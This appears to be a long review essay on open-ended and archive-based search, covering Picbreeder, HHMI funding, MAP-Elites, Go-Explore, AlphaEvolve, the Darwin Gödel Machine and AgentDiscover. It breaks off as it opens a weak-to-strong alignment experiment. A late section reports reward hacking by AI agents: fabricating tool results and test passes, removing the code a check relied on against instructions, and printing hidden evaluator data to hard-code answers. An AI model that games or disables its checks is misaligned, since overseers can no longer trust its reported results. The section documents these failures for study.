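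This account is plausible, and it implies that a search can reach its target and still produce something that is hard to build on. But in 2011 the only evidence for it was the size of the networks. In the runs that Woolley and Stanley show, the best networks had around 20 functions and 25 connections for all six targets. That is far more than Simple needs, and less than half of the connections in the original Skull. Perhaps the settings of the automated search, rather than the targets, pushed every network towards that size.

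### Two skulls that look the same

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley looked inside the networks. They trained a second network to draw the Picbreeder Skull using gradient descent, the standard training method in deep learning, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. The error was the mean squared difference between the two images at 256 by 256 pixels, and training ran for 100,000 steps. The resulting image is effectively identical to the original.

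NEAT produces irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. To make the comparison fair, the researchers rewrote the Skull's network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave the second network the same layers and functions but random starting weights, so a solution as tidy as the original was available to gradient descent.

They made two kinds of observation. For the first, they drew the neurons' outputs as pictures, which is possible because a CPPN's whole set of possible inputs is a grid of pixels. In the original, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 neurons show a pattern that hasn't already appeared in an earlier layer. In the copy, the pictures look like a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides of the skull don't match until the output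 layer.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the original network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, whereas every weight they tried in the copy distorts the image in a meaningless way. They call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network encodes one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, in several disconnected pieces, and pieces that ought to be independent interfere with each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple from Picbreeder, and with networks that use the more common ReLU function.

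The paper has no single number for how fractured a network is. The researchers chose which weight changes to print, aiming to show both networks at their best, and published the full set so that others can check. They also tested whether the copy looks disordered only because they were viewing it neuron by neuron. Changing the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on that view, still gave meaningful variations in the original and broke the copy.

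*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* suggests that large language models may have the same problem, which would make them worse at generalising and at learning new things. The evidence for this is much thinner. In one example, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three tries but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues say they can't tell from its answers whether its internal representations improved or only its coverage. A later paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), uses these pairs of networks to study the consequences of the difference. It finds that networks with unified factored representations are less prone to losing old abilities as they learn new ones.

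### Was it the target?

Gradient descent reached the Skull with a pixel-based score, which NEAT had failed to do in 20 runs, so a target alone does not make the image unreachable. Whether a search gets stuck depends on which small changes it can make. NEAT mutates a network at random and checks whether the result scores better, whereas gradient descent can adjust thousands of weights together. But gradient descent needed a layered network built from the finished Skull. When Kumar and colleagues ran it on the Skull's original wiring, it got stuck all three times.

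It's less clear that the target caused the fractured internal structure, because the two skulls also differ in other ways. People selected the Picbreeder skull, and its network grew from a handful of nodes as NEAT altered a few things at a time. The other skull's network had its full size from the start, and gradient descent altered all of it to reduce an error measure. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that starting small probably explains part of the Picbreeder network's tidiness. They think the absence of a target matters more, because Woolley and Stanley used NEAT with a target and got bloated networks. That inference is reasonable, but it depends on treating network size as a sign of fracture, and the size may have come from the settings Woolley and Stanley used.

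There is also some evidence that a network's wiring matters even when the target stays fixed. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks to copy the Picbreeder images by gradient descent, then removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. The smaller networks had clearer and more symmetric internal patterns. They scored each network by the share of its weights they could disturb while a vision-language model still recognised the object. On the skull, the butterfly and the apple, three standard pruning methods scored 0, while theirs scored above 0. The score also depended on the number of layers and peaked at a different depth for each image.

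The gains were partial, and Do and colleagues say training never reached the original Picbreeder solution. Their score is also crude, since a weight that does nothing passes the test as easily as one that neatly opens the mouth. Still, the result weakens the claim that aiming at a fixed image must produce a messy network. No one has yet run the experiment that would separate the causes, in which people would breed dense networks both with and without a target.

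### Hindsight, taste and pixels

Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after Picbreeder had found them. Nobody knows how often a second Picbreeder, starting fresh with new users, would produce the same Skull, but it is almost certainly close to never. The experiment therefore favors Picbreeder, because it compares a search that had to reach one particular image with a search that got credit for whatever it found.

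They are aware of this, and reply that the result of Picbreeder is its steady supply of interesting images, of which the Skull is just one. Natural evolution never produces the same organism twice either, and they think people should judge a search by whether it keeps discovering things. This is a fair way to judge Picbreeder, but many people who run a search need one particular thing. A researcher who wants a chatbot that weighs objections has no use for an archive of other interesting chatbots. For that researcher, the experiment shows that scoring by resemblance to the finished product can fail, but it gives no evidence that searching without a target would deliver the product.

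Another difficulty is that Picbreeder relied on human taste. Its users could recognise a half-formed face and see that it had possibilities. Woolley and Stanley point out that people can't use this ability to reach an image chosen in advance, and that breeding the Skull again from scratch by hand is virtually impossible. This suggests that taste helps mainly when people are free to change what they are looking for, but it doesn't show that a search without taste would do as well.

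In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with vision-language models. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared gallery, each choosing among 15 images for 20 generations before publishing one. They were guided only by their own preferences and a short description of the system. The researchers had wanted to let the agents decide when to publish, but fixed the session length because the agents published almost at once and ended their sessions.

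Earle and colleagues judged the human gallery more varied and more striking, and people took bigger leaps between images. One human line goes from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, while a line by the agents goes from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car. On a measure of how visually varied a gallery's images are, agents following their own preferences scored 0.614 and agents acting at random scored 0.610. Giving the agents up to 1,000 different personalities raised this to 0.665, but noisy and nondescript images then spread through the gallery, and the quality measure didn't detect them.

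Removing the target is not enough to reproduce what happened on Picbreeder. These agents had the same algorithm, the same networks, an archive and no objective, yet their choices spread the images hardly more widely than chance. The measures are rough, since they rely on how other AI models represent images, and better models or prompts might improve the result. But the experiment is fairly direct evidence that the freedom to follow one's interests is only as useful as those interests.

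The remaining objection is that matching pixels is a bad way to compare pictures, since a perfect skull drawn a few pixels to the left would score poorly. Woolley and Stanley reply that a better measure of resemblance would only reject the stepping stones more firmly. That is true of measures that score the finished image as a whole, but a search that rewarded symmetry would have kept some of the right ancestors, because symmetry came early in the Skull's line. Somebody would have to know beforehand that symmetry matters, though. Earle and colleagues also note, from earlier work, that searches for known Picbreeder images do better when they keep a range of different good candidates, which suggests that some of the damage comes from how a search uses its score.

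### The argument about science

Stanley and Lehman turned these results into a general argument in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Their earlier *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* already contains the core claim that the more ambitious an objective is, the less informative the slope of its score becomes.

For a modest goal, the next step usually resembles the goal. Someone who wants a slightly faster engine can adjust the one they have and measure the speed. An ambitious goal depends on things nobody has invented yet, which may have no visible connection to it. The first electronic computers used vacuum tubes, which engineers had developed for radio and other purposes. A committee in 1900 that funded research by how much it advanced computing would have had no reason to pay for vacuum tubes. The book advises collecting stepping stones by pursuing what is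 interesting, and it objects to funding systems that ask every scientist to state an objective and get a panel's agreement.

Examples like this one share the weakness of the Skull, because people choose them after they know the outcome. They leave out curiosity-driven work that led nowhere and planned projects that succeeded. The argument can also easily become circular, because if a planned project succeeds, a defender can say that the stepping stones must already have been in place and the goal wasn't so ambitious after all. Testing the claim requires comparing researchers of similar ability who work under different terms, and counting the failures too.

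### Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) makes a comparison of this kind among American biologists. Their usual funding is a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. The grant typically pays for a specific project with defined deliverables, lasts about three years, and is hard to renew after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, appoints scientists for about five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds "people, not projects", lets them change direction, and gives them two more years of funding if it ends their appointment.

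The paper opens with Mario Capecchi, who applied to the NIH in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and strongly advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammals. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the work. Like the Skull, this example was chosen because it ended in success. Capecchi also had a definite objective, but he ignored the reviewers' judgement of whether it was worth pursuing.

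The study covers 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI did not appoint people at random, and the researchers had no list of the runners-up, so they built a comparison group from 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied largely on NIH funding. They dropped scientists without a plausible counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to prize winners whose records more closely resembled those of HHMI appointees, and compared how each group's output changed over time.

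By this estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 per cent. The rise was 55 per cent for papers in the top 5 per cent by citations, and 97 per cent for papers in the top 1 per cent. Azoulay and colleagues also found more failures. After their appointment, HHMI scientists published about 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier ones. The scientists also moved further from their earlier topics, and their papers had newer subject keywords.

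The increase in failures is the most telling result. It fits much better with scientists taking bigger risks than with HHMI simply picking the best people, who would have no obvious reason to start publishing more flops. The timing also fits, since the two groups' output was about the same for the first three years and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. A funder that judged both groups after three years would have seen no benefit from the freer terms.

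Azoulay and colleagues discuss most of the study's limits. Selection is a serious problem, because HHMI scientists were already publishing more in the years just before their appointment, and the weighting can correct only for things the researchers could observe. A jury of eminent scientists may be good at spotting people who are about to branch out. HHMI budgets were also generous, and per dollar its scientists did not publish more papers than NIH grantees did. This objection applies less to the evidence on topics, since extra money would not in itself make somebody change subject. HHMI's terms also include detailed feedback from leading scientists, and the study can't show how much each of the terms contributed. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to less exceptional scientists, and they explicitly decline to treat them as a criticism of the NIH.

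HHMI also evaluated its scientists' output, so the comparison is not between having goals and having none. At the first review, output made no detectable difference to a scientist's chance of renewal, and HHMI dropped about 15 per cent. At the second, output mattered a good deal, highly cited papers mattered most, and HHMI dropped about 28 per cent of those who were left. The scientists controlled their direction and had several years in which a bad result would not end their funding, but they faced a demanding review at the end. This is closer to the mixtures of novelty and fitness that did best in the robot experiments than to Picbreeder, where nobody checked the results.

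## A fixed score with an archive of diverse solutions: Go-Explore to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Some search algorithms, like HHMI's terms, leave room for weak results. They still score candidates, but the score alone doesn't determine which ones survive. Usually they keep an archive in which a candidate competes only against others of its own kind, so a low-scoring candidate of a rare kind can still become a parent.

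### MAP-Elites and Go-Explore

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced the best-known version, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user picks a few features that describe a candidate's behaviour, and the algorithm looks for the highest-scoring candidate at every point in the space of those features. It divides the space into a grid of cells, and in each cell it stores the best candidate found so far, which Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, calls the elite. After scoring and storing a few initial candidates, the algorithm repeats four steps:

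1. Pick a stored candidate at random and make a small random change to it.
2. Work out which cell the new candidate belongs in.
3. Score it.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or holds something with a lower score. Otherwise discard it.

In the small maze, the cells could be one-metre squares and the score could be closeness to the goal. The archive keeps the robot that stops at the mouth of the corridor, 5 metres from the goal, because the robots in the dead end are in other squares and don't compete with it. The algorithm is then as likely to branch from the corridor as from the dead end. In the chatbot project, an archive with one cell for each kind of training method would keep the half-finished chatbot that scored 55.

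This takes many evaluations, as Mouret acknowledges. It also depends on the features as much as novelty search depends on its description of behaviour. If the grid puts the corridor's mouth and the dead end in the same cell, it keeps the robot in the dead end.

Go-Explore applies the same idea to video games in which rewards are rare or misleading. It keeps an archive of the game states it has reached, one for each cell of a grid. In each round it picks a stored state, returns to it, and only then explores, adding any new cells it reaches to the archive. Once it has found a high-scoring sequence of moves, a second phase trains a player that can repeat the result when the game behaves a little randomly.

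*Go-Explore* (2019) tested the algorithm on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, two Atari games on which most learning algorithms had done poorly. Methods that give a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states did better than those that don't, but they still struggled. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge. With cells defined using easily available knowledge about the game, it averaged 666,474, and its best run scored over 18 million. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), defined the cells by features such as the player's room number, coordinates and keys. It averaged 1,731,645 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about 150 times the previous best result, and found all 255 rooms of Pitfall.

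In the 2019 paper, better cells produced a fifteenfold gain without any change to the game or its scoring. Kistemaker and Whiteson similarly found that the choice of description could determine whether novelty search succeeded.

### AlphaEvolve and its open copies

MAP-Elites changes its candidates at random, and most random changes to a computer program break it. AlphaEvolve (2025), a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model make the changes instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution to a problem. It gives the language model some of the better ones and asks for an improved version. An evaluator, written in ordinary code, runs the new program and scores it. The system stores the program with its score and repeats the process.

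One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A program proposes the circles' positions and sizes, and the evaluator only checks that nothing overlaps and adds up the radii. According to *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEvolve improved the best known result on roughly a fifth of more than fifty open mathematical problems.

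DeepMind documented AlphaEvolve's program database, the part that matters most here, less than any other part of the system. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), the AlphaEvolve paper says only that MAP-Elites and "islands" inspired the database. Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that they guard against premature convergence, and that the system occasionally copies the top programs from one island to another.

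OpenEvolve, an open-source system built on the same plan, combines the two ideas by giving each island its own grid, with cells for features such as a program's complexity and how much it differs from others. A new program joins its parent's island and takes over a cell only if it scores higher than the program already there. These features are general enough to suit any problem, but a program's complexity may be a poor guide to whether it will lead to better programs.

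Researchers disagree about how much the diverse archive contributes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared MAP-Elites with a plain population that admits a newcomer if it beats the worst member, and concluded that MAP-Elites was clearly necessary to surpass AlphaEvolve's results. Some copying between islands also helped, but too much made the populations more alike and hurt performance.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, found much less benefit. A harness is the set of rules that determines which earlier programs the language model works on next. Gupta and colleagues started with a hill-climber that always has the model vary the best program so far, then added the parts of OpenEvolve and of a rival system one at a time. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of language model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model calls in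 total and giving every harness the same number within each combination.

No harness was reliably best. OpenEvolve's full design generally ranked below simpler ones. Enlarging the archive gave no significant gain. Occasionally picking a parent from the whole history helped in some combinations and hurt in others.

Part of this disagreement comes from different uses of the word "archive". In Gupta and colleagues' test of archive size, the archive kept the highest-scoring programs, however similar they were. Ten near-copies of the best program could fill it, so it couldn't protect an unusual candidate with a lower score. But their full OpenEvolve variants, which included MAP-Elites and islands, also did poorly. The study covered only three mathematical problems and fairly small models, with five runs of each harness per combination, so it could have missed modest gains. The safest conclusion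 is that a diverse archive helps on some problems, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve's archive contains programs that are answers to a problem, while the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) contains the agents that do the searching. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) takes its name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical proposal for an AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the DGM tests each change on a benchmark. It also keeps earlier versions in its archive, an idea for which Zhang and colleagues cite Stanley and Lehman's book.

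The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, and some Python code that gives the model two tools. One runs commands, and the other views files and edits them, but only by overwriting the whole file. Each round then goes like this:

1. The system picks parents from the archive.
2. A separate language model reads a parent's code and its log from a task it failed, and writes up one general improvement as if it were a request to a software engineer.
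3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Step 5 does not require the child to score higher than its parent, or even to differ from agents already in the archive. The DGM's diversity comes from keeping every working agent and from how it picks parents. It has no grid and no measure of novelty.

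#### How the system picks parents

Let α be the fraction of benchmark tasks an agent solves, and n the number of its children that can still edit code. Any agent short of a perfect score gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10·(α − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises with the score, most steeply around 50 per cent. The second falls as an agent accumulates children, so the system moves on from parents it has already used a lot.

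Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has four working children, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The second solves 40 per cent and has no children, so its weight is about 0.27. The third solves 20 per cent and has no children, so its weight is about 0.05. Their chances of selection are about 24, 65 and 11 per cent. A hill-climber would always choose the first agent, whereas this rule usually chooses the second and occasionally the third. The score still matters a lot, since if none of the agents had children, the best would be about ten times as likely as the worst to become a parent.

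#### What the agents may change

An agent can rewrite its tools, its prompts and the order in which it works. It can't change the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents, or the language model, which Zhang and colleagues froze because training one would cost too much. *Hyperagents* (2026), a follow-up to the DGM, adds that people designed the step that produces the improvement requests and kept it fixed. So people fixed both the score and the way the search explores, and let the agents decide how to write code.

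The agents mostly made sensible engineering changes. They learned to view part of a file and to replace a single string in it. They also began to attempt a task several times and have another model choose the best attempt.

#### Scores

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. An open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 tasks with the same language model. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used during the search. The gain on the full benchmark was smaller, from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One would expect a smaller gain after picking the best of many agents on a small, noisy test, because some of the best agent's lead is luck.

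The improvements carried over to tests that the search had never used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's result. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5. Gains were smaller for the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini, which beat the first agent by little more than a point when both ran on a Claude model.

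Twice in the history of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, a child scored lower than its parent and a descendant of that child went on to beat every earlier agent. Lehman and Stanley's argument predicts stepping stones like these. But the benchmark is noisy and some dips are only measurement error, so two dips in one lineage don't prove that the search had to pass through worse agents to reach better ones.

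### Removing the archive

Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM against three reduced versions of itself.

| Version | Which agent becomes the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Any stored agent, by the weights above | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best-scoring agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest agent that can still edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-improvement | Any stored agent, but the first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

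Without the archive, the search gained three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strong result for open-ended search, but the comparison mainly shows that a self-modifying system needs a way to return to earlier agents. Unlike a hill-climber, the version without an archive replaces each agent with its child even if the child is much worse, as long as the child can edit code. One bad change then handicaps every later agent, because a damaged agent has to make the next repair.

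The greedy version, which always builds on its best agent so far, is a better test of whether to select agents by score alone. It recovered most of the performance that the version without an archive lost, and finished 10.3 points behind the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot. Branching from agents that weren't currently the best therefore added at most about that much in these experiments.

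It may be smaller, because the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3. They report no repeats for the reduced versions, or for any version on SWE-bench, so each of those figures seems to come from a single run. Of 50 Polyglot tasks, the full DGM solved 19, the greedy version 15 and the version without an archive 7. The full DGM's 4-task lead over the greedy version could easily be luck, but its 12-task lead over the version without an archive is unlikely to be.

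Cost explains the lack of repeats. One run of the DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, and a run of either of the two main reduced versions cost about $10,000.

The DGM judges a potential parent by its own score, which can mislead if a mediocre agent would have excellent descendants. Its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides the search with a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This is similar to what Kistemaker and Whiteson wanted from a behaviour description, which would treat candidates according to their prospects. However, a lineage has to exist before it can be measured, so a new agent starts with no record.

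### Letting the agent run the search

In all of these systems, people write the rule for choosing parents before the search begins. *AgentDiscover*, from October 2026, drops that rule. Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that it is odd to build systems meant to surpass human design but give the language model no influence over the search procedure. Modern models have been trained on descriptions of MAP-Elites and similar methods and could use any of them when they suit the problem. They also cite Gupta and colleagues' result to argue that if no fixed harness is best everywhere, nobody should commit to one in advance.

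In AgentDiscover, a coding agent works in a sandbox and decides what to read, test and submit. Every submission goes into a database that the agent can search freely, along with its score, the idea behind it and the candidates it came from. The agent can imitate MAP-Elites with a single query for the best candidate under each idea, or it can go back to any candidate it likes. A session ends when the agent decides it has stalled or when its growing record of the conversation becomes too expensive to reread. A fresh agent then starts with the same database but no memory of its predecessor's reasoning.

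The system still has an archive. People decided that it should store everything and that each candidate must have a named idea, but they left the choice of parents to the agent.

The table compares AgentDiscover with four other systems. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve follow search procedures that people designed. EvoX can revise its selection policy during a run, but only within a framework its designers set. In CORAL, as in AgentDiscover, agents direct the search themselves.

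| Task | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel builder, processor cycles after $25 (lower is better) | 1,248 | 1,344 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,016 |
| Kernel builder, cycles after $118 | 1,174 | 1,156 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |
| Transaction scheduling (higher is better) | 3,774 | 3,802 | 3,984 | 4,566 | 4,651 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.6293 | 2.6001 | 2.6320 | 2.6360 | 2.6360 |
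| AHC025 programming contest, rank among the original entrants | 37th | 12th | 21st | 2nd | 1st |

In the kernel builder task, the systems had to speed up a small program on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover did better with $25 of model use than any rival did with $118. Its programs would also have come first in seven past programming contests. On eleven mathematical and systems tasks, it beat every other system on seven and tied for the best result on four.

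Farahbakhsh and colleagues say that each figure in their main tables comes from a single run and that readers should treat small margins with caution. The lead on the kernel builder task is too large for that warning to matter much, but the lead on transaction scheduling is not. A more serious problem is that the comparison changes several things at once. OpenEvolve's language model writes a candidate from what the harness shows it, while AgentDiscover's agent can run experiments and build its own tools before submitting. The eleven mathematical and systems tasks had a limit of 100 submissions, which did not count that private testing. The better results could therefore come from the extra work per candidate, and the freedom to choose parents may add little.

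CORAL's results are consistent with this doubt. CORAL beats the designed loops on transaction scheduling and in the contest, but EvoX beats it on the kernel builder. If giving agents control of the search were the main advantage, CORAL should win everywhere. Giving an otherwise identical coding agent OpenEvolve's rule for choosing parents would help settle the question, but *AgentDiscover* doesn't include that experiment.

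### Whether agents keep their ideas diverse

Agents that choose their own parents could return to the best candidate every time, which would be hill-climbing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not analyse which strategies their agents used, so we don't know how often the agents revisited weaker candidates. Their design suggests that they didn't trust the agents to do so unprompted. They instruct the agents to change ideas when scores level off, and repeat this advice in a message after each submission.

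They also found that an agent increasingly sticks to its earlier reasoning as a session goes on. In one run on the Cloudcast task, every improvement came just after a fresh agent took over. Across all their experiments, after more than five candidates without progress, a fresh start raised both the chance and the size of an improvement. The agents partly decided when to stop, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

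Farahbakhsh and colleagues ran a better controlled test of outside guidance. They copied a search at 15 points and let each copy continue with advice from a second agent, which had read the earlier sessions and written notes on how to search. A new agent beat the previous best score within two candidates in 73 per cent of the guided copies and 33 per cent of the unguided originals.

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from much longer runs of several such systems. One CORAL run on a graphics-processor task lasted a billion tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but the last improvement came after 231 million. The agents kept declaring their solutions optimal. In 98 per cent of the last 1,500 sessions they used no tools, although the system prompted them to continue. CORAL restarts an agent by resuming its old conversation,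 so each restarted agent continued from the point where it had decided to stop.

In another CORAL run, two agents built the same feature from the same parent and got the same score. They then took the same next step, even though one had posted a note claiming it.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues responded by having a separate Advisor agent choose the directions. It reads a summary of all the results and assigns a different experiment to each of several Workers. Each Worker sees its assignment and its own latest candidate, but not the other Workers' progress. It can keep improving that candidate even while the candidate scores below the overall best. When a Worker starts on a new direction, its first working result becomes its baseline even if the score has dropped, so the half-finished chatbot at 55 would be kept.

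Without the assignments, average progress fell in every comparison, with three runs of each version, and the Workers started building the same features. Together with the CORAL runs, this is fairly good evidence that several agents sharing one record of results don't reliably explore different ideas on their own, at least with mid-2026 models. It is weaker evidence about a single agent that starts afresh at intervals, which was AgentDiscover's main arrangement, and neither paper tested the other's system.

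Zhang, Ji and colleagues also found that early results could mislead. On four long software tasks, their system trailed the strongest rival after a quarter of the token budget but led on all four at the end. In Gupta and colleagues' mathematical problems, by contrast, early progress predicted the final result well. They therefore started several harnesses, dropped the weak ones partway and gave the remaining budget to the leaders, which worked better than committing to a randomly chosen harness. The same rule would have dropped the eventual winner if applied a quarter of the way through the software tasks. The difference may come from the tasks, since a program that rewrites a large piece of software has far more to build before it scores well than one that packs circles.

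### The score behind every archive

An archive can help a search get past a deceptive objective, but all of these systems still rely on the score to pick out the best candidate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran into a faulty score when they used the DGM to work on a problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a report that all tests had passed. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert special markers whenever it really used a tool, then checked whether the model copied those markers into its own text. Agents scored higher, up to a maximum of 2, when the model did not copy the markers.

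One agent reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. Against its instructions, it had removed the code that inserted the markers, so the check could not detect the fault. The archive held both agents, and the one that cheated had the higher score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had already hidden the checking code from the agents, because this kind of hacking happened more often when agents could see it.

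Farahbakhsh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in evaluators that other research groups had been using. One task is to reorder a table's rows so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. The evaluator never checked that the output contained the original rows, so a program that threw them away and repeated one long row scored 0.994, compared with 0.737 for the best valid answer. In a load-balancing task, the agents wrote programs that printed the hidden data. They then read the data in the feedback and wrote the answers into later programs.

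Farahbakhsh and colleagues repaired these flaws but left one in place. In a signal-processing task, programs have to recover a clean signal from a noisy one, and the metric rewards smoothness so heavily that the true signal scores only 0.727. They kept the metric so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. On the corrected evaluator, AgentDiscover scored 0.7948, and the four other systems also scored higher than the true signal, so the ranking on this task is weak evidence of which system is better at processing signals.

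*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second agent to review each program and reject any that exploits the evaluator before it enters the database. This helps with programs that cheat in a recognisable way, but it would probably not help with the signal-processing metric, where an over-smoothed output looks like an honest attempt.

The score also has to be inexpensive to compute. A single run in Gupta and colleagues' study used up to 1,600 model calls, each followed by an automatic evaluation. The DGM's evaluations were much more expensive, at about $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested weak agents on only 10 to save money. An archive adds to the expense because some evaluations go to candidates that aren't currently the best, and many of these never lead to improvements.

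Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, argue that searches like AlphaEvolve's work well where feedback is reliable and repeatable, and that much of science lacks this. An experiment may need a laboratory, take weeks and produce noisy results. Their system adds a statistical model that learns from past measurements, predicts how each new candidate will perform and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The system then uses its few real measurements on candidates that look promising or informative. After 200 evaluations in a simulated antibody-design task, it reached an average binding energy 18.2 per cent lower (lower is better) than a language model alone. The statistical model makes better use of each measurement, but it learns only from those measurements, so measuring the wrong thing would mislead it too.

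## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment: assigned directions against free choice

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues reported an experiment in which two teams of automated alignment researchers worked on an alignment problem whose score software can compute in a few hours. People gave each agent in one team a different starting direction, while the agents in the other team chose their own. Both teams tried to raise the same score, so any difference between them comes from how they started, not from the objective.

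### Learning from a weak teacher

The problem comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI. Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate the models' answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. A future model might write a million lines of complicated code that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues couldn't study such a model, so they replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and asked how well it could supervise a much larger one. They did this in three steps:

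1. Train the small model on correct labels and measure its performance. Then have it label new examples, which it will do with some mistakes.
2. Train the large model on the small model's labels and measure its performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling.

In step 2, the large model could simply learn to copy its teacher's mistakes. But it has already picked up a lot about the task from its earlier training on text, so the labels may only have to show it which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues measured how far this works with the performance gap recovered (PGR):

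PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of a test right, the ceiling is 80 per cent, and the large model trained on the small model's labels gets 65 per cent. The large model has gained 5 of the 20 points between the small model and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. The PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher, as happened on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025).

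The same PGR can represent different gains in accuracy on two datasets, because it depends on the size of the gap. One extra point of accuracy raises PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when the gap is 5 points.

Computing a PGR also requires the correct labels, both for the test and for the ceiling. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that nobody will have these labels for tasks that people can't judge, and they used them only because their experiment was a stand-in for that situation. They also warn that it may be easier for future models to imitate people's mistakes than it is for today's large models to imitate a small model's. A high PGR in the experiment therefore doesn't guarantee that a method will help with tasks that people can't judge.

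Before the agents started, attempts to improve the method had produced mixed results. Burns and colleagues' version of GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and nearly 80 per cent when they added a training term that rewards confident predictions. They recovered much less on the preference data used to train ChatGPT. EleutherAI, an open research group, then tried several modifications with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters. Plain training on the teacher's labels beat the teacher on 21 datasets, but no modification helped consistently. EleutherAI suggested that the plain method might already draw out nearly everything the student knew.

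### Nine agents, one score

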